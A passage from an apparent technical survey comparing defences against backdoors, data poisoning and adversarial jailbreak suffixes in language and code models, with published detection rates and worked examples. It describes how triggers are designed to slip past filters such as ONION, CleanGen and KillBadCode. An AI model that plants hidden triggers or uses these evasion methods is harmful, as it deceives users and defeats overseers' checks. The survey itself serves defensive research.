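With a false-positive rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.35% of poisoned reviews, including those with a trigger sentence. ONION missed nearly all the reviews with a trigger sentence. RAP deletes nothing, so it also avoided ONION's problem with abusive messages. It missed no more than 0.18% of the poisoned messages in five of six tests, and 9.67% in the other.

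RAP did not repeat its near-perfect results in later tests on other attacks and data. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* tested it with a looser false-positive target of 5%, which should have made poisoned inputs easier to catch. RAP still missed 43.60% of short film reviews with a trigger sentence, and 58.95% of tweets in an attack that poisons the model layer by layer. It did better than ONION in both cases.

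An older method called STRIP uses a similar idea without a tuned word. It makes several altered copies of an input and measures how much the model's predictions vary across them. Little variation suggests that a trigger is determining the prediction.

Wen and colleagues found that STRIP could detect a length trigger only under certain conditions. Their version added about 60 tokens of unrelated text to each copy, and the backdoor activated at 90 tokens. With original texts of 25 to 34 tokens, the poisoned model's predictions varied about as much as a clean model's. With texts of 65 to 70 tokens, the variation almost disappeared because the added text made the copies long enough to activate the backdoor. None of the original texts was long enough to do so, so the test had detected a poisoned model. That is useful, but STRIP is meant to identify poisoned inputs. If the backdoor activates only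 within a narrow range of lengths, the added text can also make the copies too long to activate it.

### Looking inside the model

A third approach ignores both the wording and the final prediction. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* introduced a method called DAN, which checks whether the model's internal activity looks normal. It runs BERT once on the input and records its hidden state after each of the 12 layers. For every layer, the defender has already calculated the average hidden state of clean examples in each class and how the states usually vary around it. DAN measures how far the new input is from the nearest class average:

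$$M_i(x) = \min_j\ (f_i(x)-c_{i,j})^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_{i,j})$$

Here f_i(x) is the hidden state after layer i, c_{i,j} is the average hidden state for class j, and Σ_i describes how the hidden states of clean examples vary. The inverse of Σ_i gives more weight to distance in directions where clean examples vary little. DAN then puts the distances from all layers on a common scale and uses the largest as its suspicion score.

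Checking every layer matters because different attacks are detectable at different layers. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* reports the chance that a random poisoned input lies further from the clean examples than a random clean input does, so 50% means no separation. For a basic rare-word attack, this was about 54% at the first layer and 100% from the seventh to the eleventh. For RIPPLES, a rare-word attack designed to survive further training, it was about 99% at the sixth layer but only 52% at the last, so a filter that checked only the last layer would have missed RIPPLES almost completely.

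On short film reviews, DAN missed an average of 0.51% of poisoned inputs over six attacks, compared with 9.31% for RAP and 39.53% for ONION. On full-length reviews, the averages were 3.12%, 13.62% and 25.09%. Tweets were harder to screen. In an attack that changes only the embedding of the trigger word, DAN missed 30.09% of poisoned tweets, RAP 42.69% and ONION 65.80%. DAN needs just one run of the model, but the defender needs access to the model's hidden states.

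All six attacks insert words or sentences, so these results don't show whether DAN would detect a trigger based on style or length. Some of the evidence on length is encouraging. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using their poisoned model's hidden states, and it separated them perfectly at every layer. In a clean model, the information about length had partly faded by the later layers. However, a defender would need to suspect length in advance to train this classifier, because it requires labelled examples of long and short inputs, which DAN doesn't have.

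Liu and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether the emotional trigger can be detected. Their plots of Llama 2's hidden states show emotional prompts well apart from neutral ones. But CUBE, a defence that groups training examples by their features and discards suspicious groups, caught none of the emotional examples in the question-sorting data. They attribute this to overlap between emotional and clean examples. Their poisoned question set had just 55 examples, which may have been too few to form a separate group. A detector that treats unusual hidden states as suspicious could also reject genuine messages from angry customers.

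A defender who has a clean version of the model can check the answer instead of the prompt. CleanGen compares the probabilities of output tokens with those from a clean model, and it reduced the success rate of the emotional trigger on Llama 2 from 99.55% to zero. The trigger was spread over the whole prompt, but the model still had to write the attacker's sentence word by word in its answer.

### Machine-optimised strings in prompts

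Attackers can also use odd text against a chat model that has no backdoor. They use a search algorithm to find a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The string is often unreadable and may run to 20 tokens or more. It should be easier to detect than a planted word, since a filter can look for a whole stretch of improbable text.

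The simplest filter calculates one perplexity for the entire prompt. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50, and an attacker adds 20 tokens with a probability of one in 100,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then about 2,236, far above that of normal English. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored such prompts with GPT-2 and found very high perplexities. Many kinds of harmless prompt also scored highly, so a plain threshold raised too many false alarms. They then trained a small classifier on the perplexity and length of the prompt, which resolved the false alarms and still detected most of the attacks in their test.

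A longer prompt dilutes the effect of unusual tokens on overall perplexity, and this dilution also weakens ONION. If the same 20 unusual tokens appear with 380 ordinary ones, the prompt's perplexity is only about 73. A threshold between 50 and 73 wouldn't be useful, because perplexity varies much more than that among harmless prompts.

A windowed filter deals with this by scoring short stretches separately and rejecting the prompt if any stretch is too surprising. With windows of 20 tokens, the string would give one window a perplexity of 100,000. If it were split evenly between two windows, each would still score about 2,236. However, a long harmless prompt is more likely to be rejected because it has more windows. If each harmless window has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the rest, a prompt with 20 windows has a nearly 10% chance of being rejected.

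Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Both caught all the optimised strings, but they also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a hundred contained such a string, only about 9% of the flagged prompts would contain one. It therefore makes more sense to check flagged prompts again than to refuse them outright.

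Token-level detection goes further and tries to mark the adversarial string itself. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) compare how well each token fits normal text with how well it fits an attack, where almost any token could appear. They add a penalty for every switch between the two labels. Marking one strange word in a normal sentence takes two switches, so the method tends to leave it unmarked, whereas a long run of strange tokens justifies the penalty. This makes the method more tolerant of names and typing errors than ONION is, but also likely to miss a lone planted "cf".

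Optimised strings often stop working if a few characters change, and SmoothLLM, from Robey and colleagues (2023), relies on this rather than on perplexity. It runs the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt, takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Robey and colleagues reported that this reduced the success rate of optimised strings to below 1% on several chat models.

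The vote makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely overall. If an attack survives in each of 11 copies with a probability of 20%, it wins the vote only about 1.2% of the time, but if that probability is 80%, it wins about 98.8% of the time. A harmful request in plain English is probably closer to the second case, because a model can usually read through a few typing errors. SmoothLLM also takes a lot of compute, since with 11 copies the model must generate 11 answers for every prompt.

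Scoring text by window or by token helps to find a strange passage in a long prompt, but it doesn't help against a fluent request, such as a persuasive story or an invented role, which contains no strange passage. Attackers can ask another language model to write the fluent version.

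## Can outlier filtering be applied to what a model writes?

A defender can run ONION on a model's answers instead of its prompts, since GPT-2 can score any text, but the answers usually lack the out-of-place words that ONION detects. In a prompt, the attacker has inserted such a word into a sentence someone else wrote. A backdoored model has learned the attacker's answer from ordinary-looking examples and writes it one likely token at a time, so it usually reads as smoothly as a normal answer. A made-up claim in simple words can even have a lower perplexity than a true answer full of names and figures.

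Scoring the answer with the poisoned model would be even worse, because that model was trained to give the attacker's tokens a high probability. The harmful answer would therefore not stand out as an outlier.

### ONION on translations and summaries

*Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest test of ONION on output text. Its attack, Ditto, secretly gives a translation or summarisation model a second task. For example, an English-to-German translator also classifies the English sentence as favourable or unfavourable and hides the result in the small words of the translation. The attacker gets a classifier that the translator's owner pays to run.

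Si and colleagues split 232 common German words, such as articles and conjunctions, into one set for each film-review verdict. They translated film-review sentences with Google Translate and used a German version of BERT to insert or swap in words from the matching set. A model trained on these altered translations learned to favour the same words. To read the verdict, the attacker adds up the words from each set, giving rarer words more weight. This recovered the right verdict for 84.63% of film-review sentences, while the model's score on ordinary translation fell only from 28.47 to 28.16 BLEU. The English inputs contain no trigger for an input filter to find.

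The altered text is not especially fluent; one English summary contains the phrase "whom becomes an slave". ONION therefore had awkward wording to detect, and Si and colleagues used it to flag whole texts whose average suspicion score was above a threshold. They measured suspicion by the change in average negative log-probability instead of the change in perplexity, so their thresholds aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

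| Text | Threshold | Altered texts flagged | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.01 | 84.9% | 72.3% |
| Translations | 0.066 | 77.2% | 51.1% |
| Summaries | 0.01 | 100% | 50.6% |
| Summaries | 0.066 | 88.2% | 39.7% |

ONION caught most of the altered translations, but it also flagged a large share of the ordinary ones. Altered translations made up about 1.4% of the training data. At the higher threshold, a defender would discard roughly 2.3 million ordinary translations to remove 49,000 altered ones, a precision of about 2%.

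These texts came from the training data, so the hijacked model's own translations might be easier or harder to flag. The comparison may also overstate how well ONION works, because the ordinary translations came from a general translation collection and the altered ones from short film reviews. Some of the difference in scores could come from length or subject.

Deleting suspicious words did not work well either. At the higher threshold, ONION found only 28.82% of the signal words in the altered translations, and about a third of the words it picked were not signal words. The attacker adds up evidence from many words, so they would probably still reach the same verdict.

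### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

An attacker can also leave almost the whole output untouched. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MirageBackdoor*, trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a question contains a phrase such as "How do you think", the poisoned model reasons as usual and then gives the attacker's answer. In one printed example, it works out that a house sale made a profit of $75,000 and then answers $140,000. (The correct profit is $70,000, so the reasoning contains an ordinary mistake as well.)

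The training examples continue past the end of the answer that users see. In this hidden part, the model learns to assess whether the trigger was present and whether it gave the attacker's answer. Once the model is in use, the software stops it before it writes that part. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the average attack success rate over four sets of questions ranged from 83.73% to 95.84%, depending on the model.

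Zeng and colleagues used ONION's perplexity score to measure how natural the models' reasoning was. On mathematical word problems, the average perplexity of the reasoning ranged from 16.11 to 24.62 for clean models and from 16.00 to 25.43 for poisoned models given the trigger. For three of the five models, the poisoned reasoning had lower perplexity than the clean reasoning, so perplexity would give no basis for blocking it.

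Perplexity rose when an attack tampered with the reasoning. On the smallest model, average perplexity was 21.76 for MirageBackdoor but 36.14 and 54.14 for two older attacks. The attack with the highest perplexity adds an odd extra step before the answer, which is the kind of text an outlier filter can detect.

A more direct check is to ask another model whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, which flagged 48.56% of the attacked outputs but also 38.92% of the benign ones. The rates varied a lot by subject. GPT-5 flagged 80.29% of attacked outputs and 49.19% of benign ones on common-sense questions, but only 5.73% and 5.25% on the mathematical word problems.

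That last result is hard to believe. GPT-5 should easily notice that $140,000 is not $75,000, and Zeng and colleagues themselves write that the check works well on structured mathematics. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are weak evidence that consistency checks fail.

They also examined the probabilities that the poisoned model gave its own tokens. The average log-probability was −20.69, against −20.72 for a benign model, so the poisoned model's probabilities showed no drop in confidence. A clean model given the same reasoning should assign a very low probability to the sudden change to $140,000, but this check requires a second model.

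### How CleanGen compares two models

CleanGen, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, looks for tokens that the guarded model finds much more likely than a reference model does. It gives each token x_t the suspicion score

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

where P is the guarded model's probability and P_ref is the reference model's. An unusual word that suits the context gets a low probability from both models, so the ratio stays near 1. Perplexity would count the same word as suspicious.

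CleanGen works during decoding, as follows:

1. The guarded model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads all four in a single run and gives each one a probability.
3. CleanGen calculates the ratios in order. If all four are below 20, it keeps the tokens and returns to step 1.
4. At the first ratio of 20 or more, it discards that token and everything after it. The reference model supplies its own token for that position, and the guarded model continues from there.

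One of the attacks in the CleanGen tests makes a model add a line to its programs that prints "pwned!". Suppose the guarded model has just written the start of that line, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Guarded model | Reference model | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | Kept |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | Kept |
| " | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | Kept |
| pwned | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 4,900 | Replaced |

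The reference model might write "Result" instead of "pwned". The program would still contain an unnecessary print statement, but without the attacker's message.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the guarded model's probability for a token can be 20 times the reference model's only if the reference model gives that token a probability of 5% or less. CleanGen therefore never replaces a token that the reference model gives a probability above 5%, whatever probability the guarded model gives it.

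### Results and running time

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. The last column gives the average time per token compared with normal generation.

| Attack | Behaviour the attacker wants | Success before | Success after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI sentiment steering | Slanted answers on a chosen topic | 35% | 2% | 1.50× |
| VPI code injection | Programs that print "pwned!" | 45% | 0% | 1.30× |
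| AutoPoison | Answers that favour a chosen brand | 20% | 0% | 1.21× |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | Harmful answers | 77% | 3% | 1.32× |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | Harmful answers | 65% | 2% | 1.19× |

The average time was 1.30 times normal. Scores on MT-bench, which rates how helpful a model's answers are on a ten-point scale, fell by at most 0.04 points. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, also stopped the code injection completely, but it cut that model's score from 5.02 to 2.90.

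The threshold mattered little, since no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time at any setting from 5 to 50. This suggests that the attackers' tokens had ratios well above the threshold, as "pwned" does in the invented example.

Using two models is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues also tried speculative decoding, in which a second model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them to save time. With the same pair of models, the Chat Backdoor attacks still succeeded 74% and 85% of the time. Speculative decoding is designed to preserve what the main model would have written, so the poisoned main model still determined the output.

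Looking four tokens ahead is a compromise. Checking every token separately requires many runs of the reference model, but looking too far ahead wastes the tokens that come after a replacement. If CleanGen replaces each token with probability q and looks k tokens ahead, Li and colleagues estimate the relative time as

$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

Each round takes k runs of the guarded model and one of the reference model, and produces (1 − (1 − q)^k)/q usable tokens on average. Dividing runs by tokens gives an estimate that assumes all runs take equally long and replacements are independent. With the measured q of 0.089, the estimate is 2.00 for one token per round, 1.43 for four and 2.21 for twenty. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, so the estimate is a little high, but its minimum is in the right place.

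These times come from prompts designed to trigger the attacks. On benign prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, so ordinary use should be slightly faster. At 5%, a 200-token answer would still have ten replaced tokens, all false alarms. The MT-bench scores suggest that these replacements do little harm in conversation, probably because the reference model's token usually fits the sentence too.

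However, the number of tokens CleanGen replaces is not a reliable sign of a backdoor. In the code-injection test, it replaced a smaller share of tokens in attacked programs than in benign ones, because the attacker's line was only a small part of each program. CleanGen can therefore remove an attack without the owner learning that the model has a backdoor.

### What CleanGen needs

CleanGen needs the guarded model's probability for every token and a way to replace a token partway through an answer. A closed model may offer neither. The guarded model and the reference model also need the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Otherwise "pwned" might be one token for the guarded model and three for the reference model, and their probabilities would not be comparable.

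The reference model can be weaker than the guarded one. Li and colleagues made theirs by training an open model on 2,000 examples from public datasets. The reference model can also have a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. When they used reference models poisoned by a different attack, the attack success rate stayed at or below 5%, because neither model had learned to favour the other attacker's tokens.

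If the same attacker poisoned both models, the reference model may also give the harmful tokens a high probability, which keeps the ratio low. A defender can't easily rule this out. Many open models derive from the same few earlier models or share training data, so two models from different publishers could have the same backdoor.

### When the wrong answer is plausible

All the attacks in the CleanGen tests add content that a clean model would rarely write. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, model merging, in which a user combines the weights of several specialised models into one. An attacker publishes a poisoned model, and the merged model inherits its backdoor.

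The experiments used the rare word "MG" as the trigger for two kinds of attack. In one, the model answers every triggered input with the word "merging". In the other, it gives the wrong label for the task, such as calling a hateful tweet harmless. The table shows how CleanGen affected both.

| Task | Attack success, fixed word | Attack success, wrong label | Clean accuracy, fixed word | Clean accuracy, wrong label |
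|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 100% → 0% | 95.8% → 72.4% | 74.4% → 65.2% | 74.4% → 69.8% |
| Does the text answer the question? | 100% → 0% | 96.4% → 70.0% | 84.6% → 59.4% | 84.4% → 66.8% |
| Is the tweet hateful? | 100% → 0% | 95.8% → 71.4% | 84.8% → 56.8% | 84.2% → 61.0% |

The 5% limit probably explains the difference. A clean model gives "merging" almost no probability, so the ratio is enormous. But a wrong label is one of the few plausible answers. If the poisoned model gives it a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.30, the ratio is only 3.3 and the label passes.

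To catch the wrong label, the reference model has to be at least 95% sure that the label is wrong. A model that could do this reliably could do the task itself, so the defender would have little use for the poisoned model.

The loss of clean accuracy is as serious as the surviving attacks. Yuan and colleagues used a reference model trained to sort news by topic, not specially trained for any of the three tasks. It probably gave some correct labels a very low probability and replaced them with worse ones. A more suitable reference model might have done less damage, so the test is better evidence of how CleanGen performs with a badly matched reference than of the best it can do. It does show that the small quality loss in the original experiments depends on the choice of reference model.

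MirageBackdoor's wrong answers should be easier to catch than wrong labels. After reasoning that concludes with $75,000, a competent reference model would give the answer $140,000 a probability far below 5%. If the question is multiple-choice and the reasoning is less conclusive, the wrong option might well pass the filter.

### Bias spread over a whole answer

A slanted answer could also, in theory, avoid CleanGen if the slant is spread over many tokens. If every token in an unfavourable paragraph is three times as likely under the poisoned model as under the reference model, the whole paragraph is vastly more likely, but CleanGen checks tokens separately and replaces none of them.

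The available tests suggest that real attacks are less subtle than this. CleanGen cut the success of sentiment steering from 35% to 2% in the original experiments. It also slowed generation most on that attack, which is consistent with having to replace more tokens.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assumed a stronger attacker, a company that wants the model it is building to be biased and can poison up to all of the training data. They trained versions of Llama 2 to slant answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and a second model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1.

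The unmodified model's average score was 0.13. The most effective attack, an adaptation of VPI, raised this to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the training examples contained a normal answer followed by the slanted one. CleanGen brought the scores closer to 0.13 than CROW, which retrains the model to make its internal activity more consistent from layer to layer. Das and colleagues conclude that such defences reduce the bias but either make general performance much worse or require a lot of extra computation.

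Their results for favourable bias provide little evidence for or against any defence, because the attacks barely worked. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the score of a model that was already rather positive.

### Comparing answers without probabilities

A defender who sees only the text of the answers can still change the prompt and compare the results. Sun and colleagues, whose translation tests of ONION appear in an earlier section, delete or replace words in the source sentence and examine how the output changes. Removing an unimportant word should change the translation only slightly, so a word whose removal changes the whole translation may be a trigger.

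The comparison needs a measure of meaning, because two good translations can use different words. BERTScore is a common choice. It represents each token by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text and finds the most similar token in the other answer. For answers y and y′, with all the lists scaled to length 1, it calculates

$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ y_i^{\top}y'_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y'|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ y_i^{\top}y'_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

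A value of F near 1 means that nearly every token in each answer has a close match in the other. A low value after a small change to the prompt is a warning sign.

This suits attacks that replace the whole answer, for example with the fixed word "merging", but is much less suitable for attacks that change one important detail. If a 100-token answer differs from its comparison in a single number, with a similarity of 0.6 between the two numbers, and all the other tokens match perfectly, F is 0.996. Yet one answer might be right and the other off by $65,000. Comparing the final answers separately would avoid this dilution.

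The rewrite must also remove the trigger. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the inputs to their merged model, which lowered the success rate of the fixed-word attack from 100% to between 38.4% and 45.0%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Where the attack still succeeded, comparing the model's answers before and after paraphrasing would not have detected it, because the answers would have been the same.

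Trying several rewrites of the prompt should help against a rare trigger word, though each one requires generating another full answer. It won't help if the trigger is the subject of the question. Every faithful paraphrase of a question about Joe Biden is still about Joe Biden, so a biased model gives a slanted answer to all of them. Open-ended requests can cause false alarms, because two harmless short stories written from almost the same prompt may have little in common, and a strict threshold would flag them.

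Sun and colleagues also tested a backward method, in which a model trained to recover the input from the output measures how probable the original input is. In translation, an English sentence is harder to recover from an unrelated German sentence chosen by an attacker than from a faithful translation. They found this test effective against every type of attack they tried. It also works better for tasks with many good answers, because an unexpected reply can still clearly relate to its question. But it requires a reverse model and access to that model's probabilities, and it can miss a slanted answer about Joe Biden because the answer is still clearly related to a question about him.

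### When an answer becomes the next input

In a conversation, the model normally receives its own earlier answers along with each new message. An attacker could therefore train a model to write a particular phrase in one answer and to misbehave in the next, with that phrase as the trigger. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss the trigger because the user never types it.

Wen and colleagues' length trigger already depends partly on what the model itself writes. The assistant's replies count towards the length of the conversation, so long replies help activate the model's own backdoor.

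Running ONION on the full conversation would catch the phrase only if it looked odd, and a model can write a natural sentence as easily as a nonsense word. The filter would also have to check a text that grows with every reply. CleanGen can intervene both when the model writes the phrase and when it writes the harmful answer. It will probably miss a phrase that a clean model might also have written, leaving only the harmful answer to catch.

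## Does outlier filtering work on program code?

When researchers applied ONION, with few changes, to program code, it flagged most of the harmless programs. People write code in repetitive ways, a property that software researchers call naturalness, and even a simple statistical model can predict much of it, so planted code might in principle stand out more than a planted word in a film review. The filters that did better than ONION delete something other than single words, or score the deletions differently.

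### From words to code tokens

Deleting a token from a program can break its syntax, which distorts the suspicion score. For example, deleting one bracket of a pair makes the surrounding code less probable, so the bracket gets a negative score even if it belongs to planted code.

Rare words are also normal in code. Programmers invent names for functions and variables, such as `qemu_fopen_rdma`, that may never have appeared in a language model's training data. An unfamiliar string is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering in code than in a film review.

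The trigger is often a whole statement. Attackers usually want the program to keep working, so they often use dead code, which has no effect when the program runs. In `if random() < 0: raise Exception("Fail")`, for example, the error never occurs because Python's `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. The program still passes all its tests, but a poisoned model that reads it will respond to the trigger. Deleting one token at a time can fail to expose such a statement, just as it can with two adjacent nonsense words. For instance, deleting `random` leaves `if () < 0`, which looks stranger than the original.

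Another option is to rename the program's variables. The computer ignores the change, and there is no extra statement to find.

### Testing ONION with a code model

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, compared these kinds of trigger. Their models read a Python function and either summarised it in a sentence or predicted its name. They poisoned 5% of the training examples, so that a function with a trigger would get a fixed answer such as "Load data". They used three types of trigger:

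- A fixed trigger is the same dead statement in every program.
- A grammar-based trigger is a dead statement generated at random from a template, so its condition and message vary.
- An adaptive trigger comes from AFRAIDOOR, their own attack, which renames the variables in each function. It picks names that push a small separate model towards the attacker's answer, so the names differ between programs.

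For the filter, they replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on code. They also dropped the threshold. Their version of ONION ranks the words by suspicion score and deletes the top k from every input. They measured the result with the defence success rate at k:

$$\mathrm{DSR@}k = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that no longer give the attacker's answer after } k \text{ deletions}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

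Against the fixed trigger, the rate was close to 100% for every k from 1 to 5. Against grammar-based triggers, deleting one word stopped only 3.33% of attacks on the summarising models, but 74.93% of attacks on the naming models. The rate passed 95% with five deletions for summaries and two for names. Against AFRAIDOOR, it was much lower on both tasks and hardly changed as k rose to 5. (The charts for AFRAIDOOR don't give exact values.)

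A model that has seen only one version of a trigger probably responds only when nearly all of it is present, so a single deletion is enough to disable it. A model trained on many random versions may still respond when part of the trigger is missing. AFRAIDOOR spreads its trigger over several names, each of which may occur many times, so a few deletions leave most of it in place.

These rates overstate ONION's performance because they count any answer other than the attacker's as a success, even a useless summary. They also ignore the harm to clean programs, which lose k words too. In another measurement, the study let ONION pick as many words as the trigger contained. In the summary task, most of its picks were outside the trigger, which suggests that many deletions were mistakes. The trigger accounted for 41.58% of picks when it was fixed, 21.33% when it was grammar-based and 13.22% when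 it was adaptive.

The study's results for spectral signatures, a different defence, are easy to confuse with those for ONION. Spectral signatures find the main direction in which the model's internal representations vary across a whole training set, then remove the examples that lie furthest along it. In the summary task, 94.71% of the removed examples were poisoned when the trigger was fixed, 94.97% when it was grammar-based and 1.42% when it was adaptive. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues attribute detection rates of 91.30% and 89.00% to ONION, but both numbers match their spectral-signature results.

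Human reviewers also had trouble finding triggers made by renaming variables. Three experienced Python programmers found only 4.45% of these adaptive triggers, compared with 88.89% of the grammar-based triggers and all of the fixed ones.

### Why harmless tokens score higher than the trigger

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the false alarms in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. Their first example is a function containing the dead statement `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`, which never prints the message because `exp(0.94)` is about 2.56. Every token of this trigger had a suspicion score below 0, while ordinary tokens such as `static` and `uint8_t` scored above 0. With a threshold of 0, ONION would keep the whole trigger and delete parts of the real program.

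The score for `static` makes sense because a C function declaration is usually still valid without that keyword, and the shorter version may well be more common. The trigger's tokens depend on each other, so removing any one of them makes the statement worse.

Their remedy, KillBadCode, keeps ONION's deletions but adds up the evidence from many programs:

1. Train a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code. This simple model predicts each token from the three before it.
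2. Delete each token of every program in the suspect dataset in turn, and record how much the deletion lowers the model's cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability inside the perplexity formula. Ignore deletions that raise it.
3. Add up the reductions for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
4. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and remove every program that contains a trigger from the dataset.

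If e(s) is the cross-entropy of program s, and s₋ᵢ is the program without its token i, the total for token t is

$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{i:\,s_i=t}\max\bigl(0,\ e(s)-e(s_{-i})\bigr)$$

Suppose an attacker puts the token `rb` into 200 of 20,000 programs, and deleting it lowers the cross-entropy by 0.05 in each, for a total of 10. Deleting an odd but harmless name might lower the cross-entropy by 0.5 in each of four programs, for a total of 2. ONION would score the harmless name ten times as high as `rb` in any one program, but `rb` has the higher total.

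KillBadCode is a method for cleaning training data, and it therefore can't check a single program from a coding assistant. With only one program, there are no scores to add up across programs, and an unusual name again scores highest.

### KillBadCode's results

Sun and colleagues tested five poisoning strategies on each of four tasks, for a total of 20 scenarios. The tasks were finding defects, deciding whether two programs do the same job (clone detection), searching for code and repairing code. They ran ONION with a threshold of 0 and CodeLlama, a code model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the five strategies.

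| Task | False positives, ONION | Recall, ONION | False positives, KillBadCode | Recall, KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69.19% | 25.08% | 10.07% | 100% |
| Clone detection | 62.76% | 25.99% | 9.06% | 100% |
| Code search | 79.54% | 43.12% | 6.12% | 100% |
| Code repair | 73.71% | 31.97% | 1.99% | 100% |

The paper gives an overall recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 8.30% for KillBadCode, but the false-positive rates in the 20 results printed for it average just under 7%, and the highest is 23.43%. ONION averages a false-positive rate of about 71% and a recall of about 32%.

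ONION flagged clean programs more than twice as often as it caught poisoned ones. This is odd, because a poisoned program still contains all the ordinary tokens that cause false alarms. In the recall figure, a poisoned program presumably counts as caught only if ONION identified part of the trigger.

KillBadCode's false positives also matter more than its reported precision suggests. The paper reports precision of about 78% to 100%, which is roughly what KillBadCode's error rates would produce if half the programs were poisoned. But the attackers poisoned only 1% of the training data. At that rate, with 100% recall and an 8.30% false positive rate, only about 11% of the programs KillBadCode removes would be poisoned.

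Losing some good examples from a large training set does much less harm than deleting tokens from a program that somebody wants to run. Cleaning the training data cut the attack success rate in defect detection from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% of a model trained on clean data, which also misclassifies some defective programs as safe. Accuracy on ordinary programs was only 0.25 points lower than the poisoned model's.

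A larger language model made the filter worse. With one poisoning strategy in defect detection, both the 4-gram model and CodeLlama found every poisoned program, but the 4-gram model wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean programs and took 20 minutes, while CodeLlama wrongly flagged 92.87% and took over 21 hours. Sun and colleagues argue that a large model can use the rest of the program to account for an odd token, whereas a 4-gram model uses only a few neighbouring tokens and reliably assigns a low probability to a token that wasn't in its training data.

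KillBadCode's performance depends heavily on how it splits code into tokens. In defect detection, its recall was 100% with CodeLlama's tokenizer but 8.37% with the coarser tokenizer of CodeBERT, another code model. Some attacks add `rb` to the end of an existing name, so a tokenizer that keeps the whole name together may never count `rb` separately.

Attackers could also choose more natural triggers, but two attacks designed to do this reduced average recall only to about 95% and 96%. A very common token such as `get` would be harder to find, but it also makes a poor trigger because it appears in so many clean programs. The 20 scenarios don't include AFRAIDOOR. Its names vary from program to program, so each name's total might stay low. KillBadCode also isn't suitable for triggers in comments.

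An older defence, CodeDetector, looks for tokens that influence the model's predictions rather than tokens that seem odd. It finds them using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. It then flags those that sharply reduce the model's performance when inserted into programs.

Testing tokens separately can find a one-token trigger, but it misses a backdoor that needs a complete statement. When Sun and colleagues inserted the tokens of one dead statement separately, the most damaging token, `sin`, lowered the model's score by only 0.01, below CodeDetector's published threshold of 0.3. CodeDetector's code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the description. They left its overall results out of their main comparison because they could not confirm that their version was correct.

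### Deleting a line at a time

If a trigger is a whole statement, deleting whole lines is a more natural test. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, propose a filter called DePA that does this. Let p_j be the perplexity of the program, together with a description of its task, after line j has gone. DePA scores line i by averaging these values for all the other lines:

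$$L_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_j$$

DePA's formula is written differently from ONION's but ranks lines the way ONION's ranks words. The sum of all p_j is the same for every line, so L_i is high when p_i is low, that is, when the program is more predictable to the language model without line i. DePA differs from ONION in deleting lines instead of words and in its threshold. It flags a line if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that program, so a program that is unusual throughout doesn't necessarily get many lines flagged.

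Tsai and colleagues inserted dead code into 5% of the programs in four Python collections. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). DePA averaged 0.28. ONION averaged 0.14 at best with CodeLlama, which DePA also uses, and 0.09 with CodeGPT, no better than flagging every program, which would score about 0.095. DePA was also more than 20 times as fast as ONION with CodeLlama, because a program has far fewer lines than tokens.

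An F1 of 0.28 is still low. If DePA caught every poisoned program, only about 16% of the programs it flagged would be poisoned. The relative threshold is probably part of the problem, since most programs have some line that is unusual compared with the rest. If line scores were independent and followed a bell curve, a clean ten-line program would have about a 50% chance of containing a flagged line. Raising the threshold to 1.9 standard deviations increased F1 to 0.45, which fits this explanation.

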